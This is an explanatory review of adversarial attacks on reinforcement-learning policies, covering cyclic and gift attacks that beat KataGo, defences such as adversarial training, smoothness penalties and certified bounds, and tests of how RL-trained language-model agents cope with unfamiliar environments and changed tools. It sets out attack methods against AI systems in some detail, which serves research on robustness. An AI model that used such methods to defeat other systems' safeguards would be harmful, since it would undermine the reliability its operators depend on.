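Training the passing attacker took about 20 days on one V100, a type of graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the researchers' estimate of the computing used to train KataGo. The cyclic attacker took 2,223 processor-days, or 14 per cent of that estimate, although a version from about halfway through its training already won 94 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Under a later, higher estimate of KataGo's training, the cyclic attacker's share is 10 per cent.

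These attacks also put a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. Nobody can calculate the exact figure, because Go has about 10 to the power of 172 possible states. A perfect player that took each colour equally often would hold any opponent to a 50 per cent win rate. The attacker won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

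Finbarr Timbers and others used a method similar to the KataGo attack against a private copy of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns by self-play. They won 90 per cent of games when the copy played without search and 65 per cent when it searched with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the copy's strength was somewhere between that of a top-300 human player and slightly above that of the best human, so it may not have been superhuman.

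### Other programs and human attackers

The cyclic attacker had trained only against KataGo, and its search predicted KataGo's replies even when it played other programs. It still won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo, both at superhuman settings. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

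Human experts did much better with the same idea. Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and won 14 of 15 games against an independently run KataGo bot, the strongest opponent available on the server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat any opponent.

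Pelrine's method was to set up an inner group for the program to encircle, surround the resulting ring, and secure the capture before the program defended. Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

These games show that the attack does not depend on an exact sequence of moves or on fine details of KataGo's weights. They also show that an attacker can develop a strategy against a program that anyone can download and then use it against a private one.

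### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and others tested whether a Go program could resist newly trained attackers. They wanted a program that avoids mistakes a person would easily avoid, takes a lot of computation to attack, and can correct its errors by searching longer. They tried training on hand-made positions, training through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and using a different type of network.

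The table gives the main results, with the undefended KataGo and an earlier test by Wang and colleagues for comparison. The cost column gives the attacker's training as a share of the victim's, including the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

| Victim | Attack | Relative cost | Attacker's win rate, by victim's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million |
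| KataGo, May 2023, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round attacker | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
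| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New "atari" attacker | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

#### Hand-made positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began the first defence in December 2022. He selected ring positions from the attacker's games and added variants in which similar groups had different numbers of liberties. About 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games started from these positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent.

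Even this small share made the original attacker much less effective. Against the May 2023 network, it won 5.9 per cent of games without search and none of 400 games at 1,600 visits. But after another 1,155 processor-days of training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, now usually at the middle of one side instead of near a corner.

Tseng and colleagues trained further attackers against the December 2023 network. One of them used a new method, the *gift attack*, which does not need a ring. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid that capture because it would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. As a result, one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network had trained under this rule and receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The attack worked at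 512 visits, a superhuman setting for this network, but its success fell sharply above 1,024 visits.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, down from 91 per cent, and the cyclic attacker won 3 per cent at 4,096 visits, down from 65 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which builds larger, longer rings. It won 75 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

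Training this attacker took only 293 processor-days beyond those already spent on the earlier attacker it started from, whereas the weaker attack on the December network had taken 1,098. The attacker for the May network also did better against the December network, so the difference doesn't show that the May network was easier to defeat. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training against the December network was slow and settled on an unusually narrow kind of ring. The computation needed for one attack is therefore an unreliable measure of a program's robustness.

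#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the victim against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved victim. They began with the June 2022 KataGo and completed nine rounds. The victim played 18 per cent of its training games against the attacker, a far larger share than in KataGo's own training, and the rest against itself.

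The victims quickly learned to beat the attacker they had trained on, winning more than 95 per cent of games when they used 256 visits. They could also still beat attackers from earlier rounds. Across the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 processor-days and training the attackers took 5,114, so finding the next attack took about 18 times as much processor time as defending against a known one.

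The final attacker nevertheless won 42 per cent of games against the final victim at 65,536 visits. All nine attackers captured rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A person who knows how to stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop the others, but the victims had to learn each variation separately.

The defence did make some new attacks much less effective. Tseng and colleagues trained the "atari" attacker from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to capture rings. It learned a complicated ring attack that leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The win rate of another new attacker, which starts its games by passing several times, fell from 91 to 5 per cent over the same range.

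Both attackers used 600 visits per move, slightly more than the victim's 512, but this difference does not explain their success. The passing attacker did just as well against the same victim with only 64 visits, and both attackers won some games even without search.

The low win rates at 4,096 visits are a real gain, but they don't show that the victim is safe at that setting. The ninth-round attacker won 59 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits, although it too had trained only against victims with at most 512. Training progress is also a poor guide to whether an attack will eventually succeed. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred processor-days, then suddenly learned a strategy that worked against KataGo with much more search.

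The repeated training also made the victim slightly weaker at normal Go. The June 2022 KataGo won 66 per cent of games against it when both used 4,096 visits, though Tseng and colleagues estimate that the victim was still clearly superhuman.

#### A vision transformer

KataGo and the other affected programs probably all use convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network mainly combines information from nearby points, so the network might have difficulty recognising a large ring. A *vision transformer* divides the board into small patches and lets information pass directly between distant patches. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer and trained it entirely by self-play.

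They estimate that it reaches the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits and exceeds it at 65,536. It also won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying a notoriously difficult opening, which its opponent agreed to avoid in the next game.

The original cyclic attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against the new transformer program at 512 visits without having trained against it. After further training, the attacker won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. The 467 per cent in the table is high because it includes the attacker's original training against KataGo and because the transformer had trained for only 563 processor-days. The attacker's further training took 409 processor-days.

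#### People against the defended programs

Pelrine repeated attacks on several of the defended programs by hand. He beat the transformer at 65,536 visits and found this the easiest attack to carry out. He beat the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, using the large ring from the attack on the May 2024 version. The attack that Tseng and colleagues had trained specifically for the December network took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo did not search. The narrower attacks require more precision than a person can easily manage.

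### Why the programs misjudge rings

The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the only cause, but the type of network may still matter somewhat. Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network by the same procedure, and it became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. They also cite another group's finding that a hybrid of the two designs handled ring positions better than a convolutional network but still made mistakes. A much deeper transformer might do better, but the one Tseng and colleagues trained was vulnerable even on 13-by-13 boards, where information has less distance to travel.

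Wu suggested that the network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe. To count a group's liberties, the network has to pass information from stone to stone. In a ring, that information can return to where it started. If the network cannot detect that it has already counted those liberties, it will count them again and rate the ring as much safer than it is.

Tests with nearly identical positions support part of this account. In an 11-by-11 position that Black should win, the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning at 512 visits. When Tseng and colleagues changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues made similar changes to positions they tested on KataGo, keeping the best moves and the fate of every group the same, and the evaluations from many versions of the network changed greatly.

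Inside the network, the clearest differences between positions with and without a ring appeared in a few channels of layer 26. Wu's training on ring positions had changed the same channels. These results are good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, but they do not confirm that the network counts liberties more than once. The explanation also does not cover the gift attack.

Self-play may explain why training did not correct the error. Rings are rare in normal games, and when one does appear, an opponent with the same network misjudges it too. Neither player then learns to attack the ring, so neither gets much practice defending it. Tseng and colleagues started one attacker from KataGo's own weights, and it made no progress against KataGo in 50 million training steps. The successful attackers had started from random weights or from those of other attackers. Gleave and colleagues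 had seen a similar result with simulated robots.

The evidence that self-play causes the vulnerability is still indirect. The affected programs whose methods are public all learned in a similar way, and nobody has tested an equally strong Go program that learned differently. A shortage of rings in training cannot fully explain the failures either, because the victims in the nine-round experiment played thousands of games against ring attackers and still failed on new variations. Those games covered only a few kinds of ring at a time, so greater variety might have helped. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences lack both variety in training and the ability to generalise from the examples they are given.

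### Which versions of KataGo this evidence covers

The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024. KataGo's training site announced the first network of a larger design, b28, on 2 May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack this design because they would have had to adapt their software to it.

KataGo's training has continued since then. Its May release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list experimental support for training transformers, though the main playing program could not yet run them. The current networks may be more robust than the May 2024 version, but there appears to be no published test of newly trained attackers against an official network from 2025 or 2026.

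## Trials of defences

The repeated training that made KataGo harder to beat was a defence against an opponent, whereas most other work on defences aims to protect policies from disturbances to their observations or dynamics, usually in Atari games and simulated robots. The simplest defence, training the policy on attacks, often produced policies that played badly and were still easy to attack. Three later methods did much better. One penalises changes in action, another alternates between training the policy and training an attacker, and the third calculates a limit on what any attacker can do. Stronger attacks have since lowered some of these defences' scores, and there is little evidence that the defences help a policy cope with other kinds of change.

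### Why training on attacks often failed

Adversarial training comes from image classification, where developers alter the training images and teach the classifier to give the original labels. The correct label stays the same whatever the classifier answers. In RL, however, an altered observation changes the action, which changes what happens next, and the policy learns from the resulting episode. If the attacks are too strong, the policy rarely earns any reward and has little to learn from.

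In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained policies under attack on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When tested without an attack, ordinary PPO earned a reward of 3,168, PPO trained with attacks on half its steps earned 174, and PPO trained with attacks on every step earned 6. In Pong, a DQN policy trained with attacks on half its frames averaged 10.1 points without an attack and −21, the lowest possible score, under attack.

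The attack used to train the PPO policies was also poor. A good attack searches for the false observation that leads to the worst action in the true state. PPO estimates the values of states but not of actions, so the attack instead chose the false observation with the lowest estimated value. Zhang and colleagues themselves explain that this is the wrong target, because a policy may still choose a sensible action when the observation it receives has a low estimated value.

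The collapse on Hopper did not recur when Zhang and colleagues tested the same kind of training again in their 2021 paper. The policy earned 2,755 without an attack, but only 291 under the strongest attack, compared with 636 for ordinary PPO. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general criticism that attacks borrowed from image classification treat each step separately, although a policy can often make up for one bad action later. A policy that trains only on such attacks gets little practice against attackers that plan ahead.

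### Penalising changes in action

The smoothness penalty in the 2020 paper does not require anyone to attack the policy while it plays. The policy collects its training episodes from true observations, and the penalty affects only the update that follows. For a robot controlled by PPO, whose network outputs an average setting μᵢ for each motor *i* and adds random variation of size σᵢ, training works as follows:

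1. The policy plays a batch of episodes as usual.
2. For each state *s* in the batch, the program searches within the budget for the false observation ŝ that would change the motor settings most.
3. It calculates ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ² for that observation and adds up the results over all the states.
4. It multiplies the total by a chosen weight, adds it to PPO's usual loss, and updates the network.

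Suppose a motor's average setting is 0.2 for the true observation and 0.5 for the worst false one, and σ is 0.3. The motor then adds ½ × (0.3/0.3)² = 0.5 to the penalty. If the false observation changed the setting by only 0.03, the motor would add 0.005.

The search in step 2 cannot start by following the gradient from the true observation, because the change in action there is zero, its minimum, which makes the gradient zero too. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or calculate an upper limit on the change and reduce that limit instead.

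For DQN, the penalty grows when a permitted false observation brings another action's estimated value close to or above that of the original choice. Once the original choice leads by a set margin, a larger lead does not reduce the penalty further.

A larger weight does not always make the policy more robust. In the 2021 paper's Hopper tests, the largest weight cut the return without an attack from 3,705 at the usual setting to 1,436. At every weight tested, the policy scored lower under attack than the best policy trained with a learned attacker.

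### Training in turns with a learned attacker

The penalty makes the network respond less to small changes, but a policy can fail under attack even if its network is perfect, as the grid-world agent that walked into a trap showed. ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), the method in the 2021 paper, tries to correct the policy's strategy as well. The program freezes the attacker while the policy learns from a batch of episodes with altered observations. It then freezes the policy while the attacker learns from its own batch, receiving the negative of the policy's reward. These two steps repeat, so the attacker adapts to each improvement in the policy.

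When the attacker is fixed, the altered observations make the task a POMDP, so the best policy generally needs memory. In the grid world, Zhang and colleagues calculated a policy with memory using an existing program for solving small POMDPs. This policy almost eliminated the effect of the attack, although its memory had only eight possible states. Exact calculation is impractical for the simulated robots, so for those they used PPO to train a network with memory.

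Memory did not help without ATLA. On Ant, the four-legged robot, ordinary PPO with memory scored −513 under the strongest attack, while ATLA scored 33 without memory and 716 with it. The smoothness penalty alone scored 2,511, and combining it with ATLA and memory raised the score to 3,765. On Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, which have far fewer inputs, ATLA with memory beat the penalty alone.

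### Certified bounds

A certified bound covers every attack within the budget, not just those already tried. To calculate it, the method starts with the range of values the attacker can give each input and works out, layer by layer, how far the network's internal values could move. Exact limits would take too long to compute, so the method bounds each nonlinear unit's response above and below with simpler functions, which gives a range at least as wide as the true one.

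Suppose the estimated value of the chosen action stays between 4.0 and 5.0 over all permitted observations, and the value of the next best action stays between 2.5 and 3.8. No attacker within the budget can reverse their order, so the action is certified. If the second range extended to 4.2, the action would not be certified, although there might still be no attack that changes it.

Zhang and colleagues also used these limits inside the smoothness penalty, so that the network learned to keep them tight. In four Atari games, with changes of up to one brightness level allowed in each pixel value, they could certify 100 per cent of actions in Pong and Freeway, 98.4 per cent in Bank Heist and 47.5 per cent in Road Runner. When they trained with a gradient search instead of the limits, they could certify no actions in any of the four games.

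If every action in an episode is certified, the attack changes neither the episode nor its score. This guarantee fails once a single action might change, because the game could then reach states that the normal episodes never visited. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues consider a certified return impossible for most RL tasks. A certificate also does not cover changes larger than its budget, such as the replacement scenes that diffusion models can generate.

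The table gives results from both papers. The six attacks on Ant included random noise and a learned attacker. The attack on Bank Heist followed the network's gradients for ten steps.

| Task | Training | No attack | Under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | −872 | Strongest of six |
| Ant | Earlier adversarial training | 3,469 | −672 | Strongest of six |
| Ant | Smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 | Strongest of six |
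| Ant | ATLA with memory | 5,612 | 716 | Strongest of six |
| Ant | ATLA with memory and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | Strongest of six |
| Bank Heist | Ordinary DQN | 1,308 | 56 | Ten gradient steps |
| Bank Heist | Earlier adversarial training | 1,126 | 9 | Ten gradient steps |
| Bank Heist | Penalty with certified bounds | 1,235 | 1,232 | Ten gradient steps |

### Attackers that hold back

Training against the strongest attacker makes a policy more robust but can greatly reduce its normal performance. In tests on four simulated robots, Li and colleagues found that this training cut the return without an attack by 32 to 72 per cent. Two recent methods use a less destructive attacker.

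Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the strength of the attack to the situation. They give the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, an agent can recover even if it observes almost nothing, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing practically impossible. Their rule leaves a share α of the difference between normal and worst-case return within the agent's reach:

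return still possible ≥ worst-case return + α × (normal return − worst-case return).

If the return from a state is 1,000 without an attack and 200 under the strongest one, α = 0.6 means that an attack must leave a return of at least 680 possible. Nobody can calculate these returns exactly in a large task, so Schott and colleagues train a network to predict the return a recent copy of the policy would get under attacks of different strengths. The program checks 40 strengths, finds the largest that satisfies the rule, and draws the actual strength at random from a distribution based on it.

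In a grid world used to illustrate the rule, the attacker disturbs the dynamics, so a move may not take the agent where it intended. Planning for the worst case made the agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. With α = 0.3, it reached the goal.

The main experiment took a policy that had already learned to run on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and trained it further with altered observations. Policies trained at one attack strength withstood that strength but did much worse at others. Training at random strengths protected policies against a wider range. The new rule with α = 0.6 did better than random strengths at every strength tested and with no attack. This is good evidence for varying the attack during training, but it comes from one simulated robot and three training runs per setting.

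In BAR-PPO, Li and colleagues instead have the attacker look for the false observation that changes the policy's behaviour most, whether or not the change lowers the return. They combine training against this attacker with ordinary training. On HalfCheetah, training against the strongest attacker gave a return of 1,412 without an attack and 1,079 under the worst of six attacks. BAR-PPO gave 4,837 and 3,181 respectively. Of the five methods compared, it also had the best worst-case score on all four robots, although it beat the smoothness penalty by only 4 per cent on Hopper.

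### Caution when choosing an action

Pessimistic Q-learning defends an agent by listing the possible true states and taking the action with the best worst case. It applies this caution both when learning and when choosing actions. To find out which provides the protection, Venkatesh and colleagues trained one set of value estimates with cautious updates and another with ordinary updates, both under attack. They then used each set with both cautious and ordinary action selection.

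In the first test, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid to reach gold and avoid a bomb, while an attacker can misreport the agent's position by one cell. The researchers repeated the experiment 500 times and recorded each agent's worst result across 21 learned attackers and a run without an attack. Agents that chose actions cautiously had a better worst result than those that chose normally in 89.6 per cent of repetitions when their estimates were trained cautiously, and in 76.4 per cent when they were not. Cautious training also helped, but less than cautious choice.

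The advantage is less clear when each agent faces only the attackers trained against its own rule. With the ordinary updates, cautious choice averaged −611 and ordinary choice −564, although the cautious agent's attackers had more information. Without an attack, ordinary Q-learning averaged 7, while the fully pessimistic agent averaged −687 and reached the limit of 1,000 steps in about 70 per cent of its episodes.

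Results from a continuous version of the same grid support the conclusion better. Against a search adapted to each agent, agents using the two sets of estimates averaged 0.8 and 1.9 with cautious choice, and −15.4 and −17.0 without it. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the researchers added cautious choice to ordinary networks without retraining them. The networks kept the maximum score of 500 under random noise and under a random search for harmful observations. Without cautious choice, they averaged 291 under the noise and 300 under the search.

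A developer could therefore add this protection to a finished policy, but would need an upper limit on the attacker's budget and a way to track the possible true states. In the continuous tests, Venkatesh and colleagues used an exact model of the dynamics, which is rarely available for a real machine. In CartPole, the protection made each decision take about 34 times as long, though still only about a millisecond.

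### The RoAd-RL benchmark

Papers on defences often use their own code, attacks and budgets, which makes their results hard to compare. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) provides a software library that combines any policy, attack and defence in the same test. Its benchmark covers only defences that process observations before they reach an already trained policy, so it does not compare the training methods described above.

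The trials used agents trained with DQN, PPO and SAC on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, and on a motorway driving task. The attacks were the one-step fast gradient sign method, a ten-step version, and one that changes only the most influential inputs. The score for each combination is the average return over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the return without an attack, so 1 means no loss. The table gives some of the results.

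| Policy and attack | No defence | Temporal smoothing | Rounding | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN, one step | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander, DQN, ten steps | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.429 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander, SAC, ten steps | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.634 |
| Motorway, DQN, ten steps | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.911 | 0.979 |
| Motorway, SAC, ten steps | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.170 |

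On LunarLander, temporal smoothing, which averages the last three observations, has the best score for DQN under both gradient attacks and for SAC under all three attacks. The gain is clearest for SAC under the ten-step attack and very small for DQN. The PPO results mean little because the policy had hardly learned the task.

On the motorway, the same defence roughly halved SAC's score, although the attacks had done no harm. The detector, which replaces suspicious observations with the last one it accepted, was far worse than no defence in both SAC tests. On LunarLander, scores with the detector barely depended on the attack, so the detector itself probably caused the damage. PPO on the motorway scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence. The policy may make almost no use of its observations, so the constant score may not reflect robustness.

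### How a defence can look stronger than it is

A weak attack can make even an undefended policy look safe. In the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary PPO on a simulated humanoid scored 5,271 without an attack, 5,495 under an attack from earlier research, and 884 under the strongest of their attacks. Weak attacks can also make defended policies look safer than they are. When Li and colleagues retested the smoothness penalty on Walker2d, the policy scored 4,875 without an attack and 4,833 under an attack that maximises the change in action. Its score fell to 3,356 under a learned attacker and to 997 under the attack that combines a learned director with the victim's gradients.

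Attackers can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In CartPole, Venkatesh and colleagues trained an attacker that earned reward only through the policy's losses. Against four of the five pessimistic agents, it never ended an episode during training, so it had nothing to learn from. They did not count this result as evidence of robustness. In RoAd-RL, the ten-step attack did less damage to DQN on LunarLander than the one-step attack, although more steps should allow a better search. Each step is a tenth of the budget by default, so the attack uses the full budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Larger steps might have found stronger attacks.

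A strong attack may miss a defence's weakness if it ignores the defence. The pessimistic agent in the small grid averaged −159 against learned attackers that could observe its true position but not its list of possible states. When new attackers could also observe the list, its average fell to −435. RoAd-RL calculates the attack on the policy before applying the defence, so the attack does not take the defence into account. An attack designed for temporal smoothing could push three observations in a row in the same direction, so that averaging would not cancel the effect. The defended versions of KataGo likewise beat the old attackers but lost to new ones.

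The number of training runs matters because policies trained in the same way can differ greatly under attack. Venkatesh and colleagues trained five ordinary CartPole agents that all scored 500 in normal conditions. Under random noise they scored 215, 152, 500, 116 and 471. A researcher who had trained only the third agent would have concluded that the method needs no defence. The RoAd-RL results come from six trained agents, one for each combination of algorithm and task, so its repeated tests measure variation between episodes but not between training runs.

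Some uncertainty remains even when a paper trains many agents. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per method and Li and colleagues trained 17, and both reported the median agent. Under a learned attacker with the same budget, the smoothness penalty scored 2,511 on Ant in the first paper and 4,227 in the second. On HalfCheetah it scored higher in the first paper, with 3,028 against 1,443. Differences in tuning and in how the attackers were trained may explain part of this. A small lead for one defence in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

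### Whether one kind of robustness brings another

Robust training sometimes improves performance even without an attack. With the smoothness penalty, the humanoid's return rose from 5,271 to 6,624. Zhang and colleagues also applied the penalty to DDPG, another method for controlling robots, and the return rose from 1,487 to 2,254 on Ant and from 1,870 to 4,540 on Walker2d. The DDPG figures come from the agents with the median score under attack, so they are not typical of scores without an attack, and they vary widely between episodes. The penalty may have helped the humanoid, which is usually hard to train, by making learning more stable.

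The benefit does not extend to HalfCheetah, where the 2021 paper reports that the penalty cut the normal return from 7,117 to 3,632, while Li and colleagues found only a small loss, from 5,048 to 4,780. All these scores come from the environment in which the policy trained, so they show that robustness need not reduce performance there, but not that it helps in new situations.

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered Atari images in ways that do not depend on the policy, by changing the brightness and contrast, blurring, rotating or shifting the picture, changing its perspective, or adding compression errors. Ordinary policies scored much worse on the altered images. Shifting the picture in Pong by two pixels along one axis and one along the other reduced the score to −21. Rotating the picture in Bank Heist by 1.4 degrees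 reduced the score by 99.7 per cent.

Policies trained with the DQN version of the smoothness penalty were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to several of these changes. The penalty protects against tiny changes to each pixel's value, but shifting the picture by one pixel can turn pixels at the edge of every object from black to white. This explains why the protection might not carry over, but not why the policies became more vulnerable. Korkmaz's result is direct evidence against treating resistance to small attacks as a measure of general robustness. It concerns image-based games, so it does not conflict with the gains on simulated robots that observe joint positions and speeds.

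Training against disturbed dynamics may generalise better. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Lerrel Pinto and others, who trained a policy together with an opponent that acts directly on the environment. The policy coped better with both the disturbances and changes in mass and friction. These all affect how the robot moves, whereas an attack on single pixel values has little in common with a rotated picture.

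## Language models and robot models trained by reinforcement learning

The policies in the defence trials started from random weights and learned one game or one robot task. A policy built on a language model starts from a network already trained to predict text from a huge and varied collection. Developers usually train it to imitate good answers and then adjust it with RL. Such a policy can follow instructions that were not in its training data, and it starts RL with some knowledge of kitchens and shops. The findings from games may therefore not apply to it.

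### How RL adjusts a language model

A language-model agent observes its instructions and a record of all the text it has written and received during the episode. This record serves as the policy's memory. The agent's actions are also text, often reasoning followed by a command such as a search query.

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

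Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0, Aᵢ is +1.73 for the successes and −0.58 for the failures. If all eight fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the task. RL therefore needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds.

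The starting model is also the baseline for tests of generalisation. It may already do fairly well in an environment, and RL in a different environment can raise or lower its score there.

### Harder tasks and unfamiliar environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two Qwen2.5 language models, of about 3 billion and 7 billion weights, with GRPO. They used five text environments. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that matches a request, and in SearchQA, it answers questions with a search engine. It crafts items from *Minecraft* in TextCraft, does household chores in AlfWorld, and moves through a grid world in BabyAI.

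Xi and colleagues first divided each environment's tasks into an easy and a hard half. Training on the easy half alone raised the larger model's score on hard WebShop tasks from 17.4 to 77.5. On hard SearchQA tasks, training on the easy half raised its score only from 10.4 to 21.1, and training on the hard half raised it only to 27.0. They recommend training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards, but in their results this order gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

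They then trained the model in one environment and tested it in the other four without further training. The table gives the larger model's scores out of 100.

| Training environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
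| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| AlfWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

RL raised scores by an average of 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in unfamiliar environments. Of the 20 scores in unfamiliar environments, 15 rose and five fell. BabyAI accounted for more than half of the total gain in these environments, and without it the average gain is about 1.7 points.

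Some skills carried over. Before training, the agent tended to paste the whole request into WebShop's search box. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details instead, and its WebShop score rose by 18.5 points.

In the worst result, training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on this list, which WebShop does not provide. That would be a shortcut much like relying on the opponent's paddle in Pong. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so dependence on the list cannot be the whole explanation.

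In preliminary experiments, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026, *Paying Less Generalization Tax*) found that as RL continued, scores rose in the training environment but fell in unseen environments. This does not directly conflict with the more favourable trend above, because they used a different language model, Llama-3.1-8B.

Liu and colleagues also looked for features of a training environment that improve performance in other environments. Realism mattered less than they expected. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, helped more in a simulated science laboratory than training on AlfWorld did, even though AlfWorld and the laboratory involve similar handling of objects. The more useful training environments gave the agent a lot of information to sort through and required long plans. With only four environments, this pattern could be a coincidence, so Liu and colleagues tested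 one part of it by adding irrelevant details to the observations during training. Performance in other environments consistently improved. Letting the model reason step by step during RL also helped preserve its performance in other environments, though it did not always raise the score in the training environment.

### Training in one environment after another

Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones. To test this, Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. The model generally did about as well in the second environment as one trained only there, and kept most of its skill in the first. For example, when it learned TextCraft after WebShop, it scored 82.5 in TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for a model trained only there, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3.

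Training in all five environments one after another gave results comparable to training on a mixture of them, although the model sometimes lost more of its performance on AlfWorld and SearchQA. A developer can therefore add an environment later without retraining the model from scratch.

This does not solve the problem of environments left out of training. A model trained on TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but further training on BabyAI lowered that to 23.0. The order of training also mattered, with BabyAI followed by SearchQA giving a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it an easier environment to start with.

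### Changed requests, tools and domains

An agent may also have to cope with changes inside a familiar environment, such as a software update that renames a tool. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that looks up places in Beijing. Its 12 tools perform tasks such as finding a place's coordinates from its name or calculating a ticket price. The researchers replaced real names and telephone numbers with random ones so that the agent could not answer from memory.

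They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and another with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example solutions word by word. They used similar amounts of computation for both. The table shows each copy's accuracy on 880 test tasks at the end of training. For changes that affect one tool at a time, the figure is an average over three tools.

| Change at test time | SFT | RL |
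|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Request reworded | 78.3% | 74.8% |
| Request padded with irrelevant text | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| Tool given a random name | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Familiar tool name now has a different function | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| Tool returns nothing | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Error message names a replacement tool | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| Inputs and outputs of tools reversed | 39.7% | 43.6% |
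| Same structure, medical tasks | 59.2% | 87.8% |

The RL agent did better than the SFT agent with changed tools and in the new domain. When an error message recommended another tool, the RL agent usually switched, while the SFT agent often carried on as if the first tool had worked. Both agents lost about half of their normal accuracy when the researchers reversed the direction of the tools, so that a tool for finding a telephone number from coordinates instead found coordinates from a telephone number.

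The RL agent was more sensitive to the wording of requests. In one padded request, the user greets the agent and chats about some old notes before asking where a telephone number belongs. Such padding lowered the RL agent's score by 30 points and the SFT agent's by 7. The reason is unclear, but the result rules out a simple ranking of the two methods.

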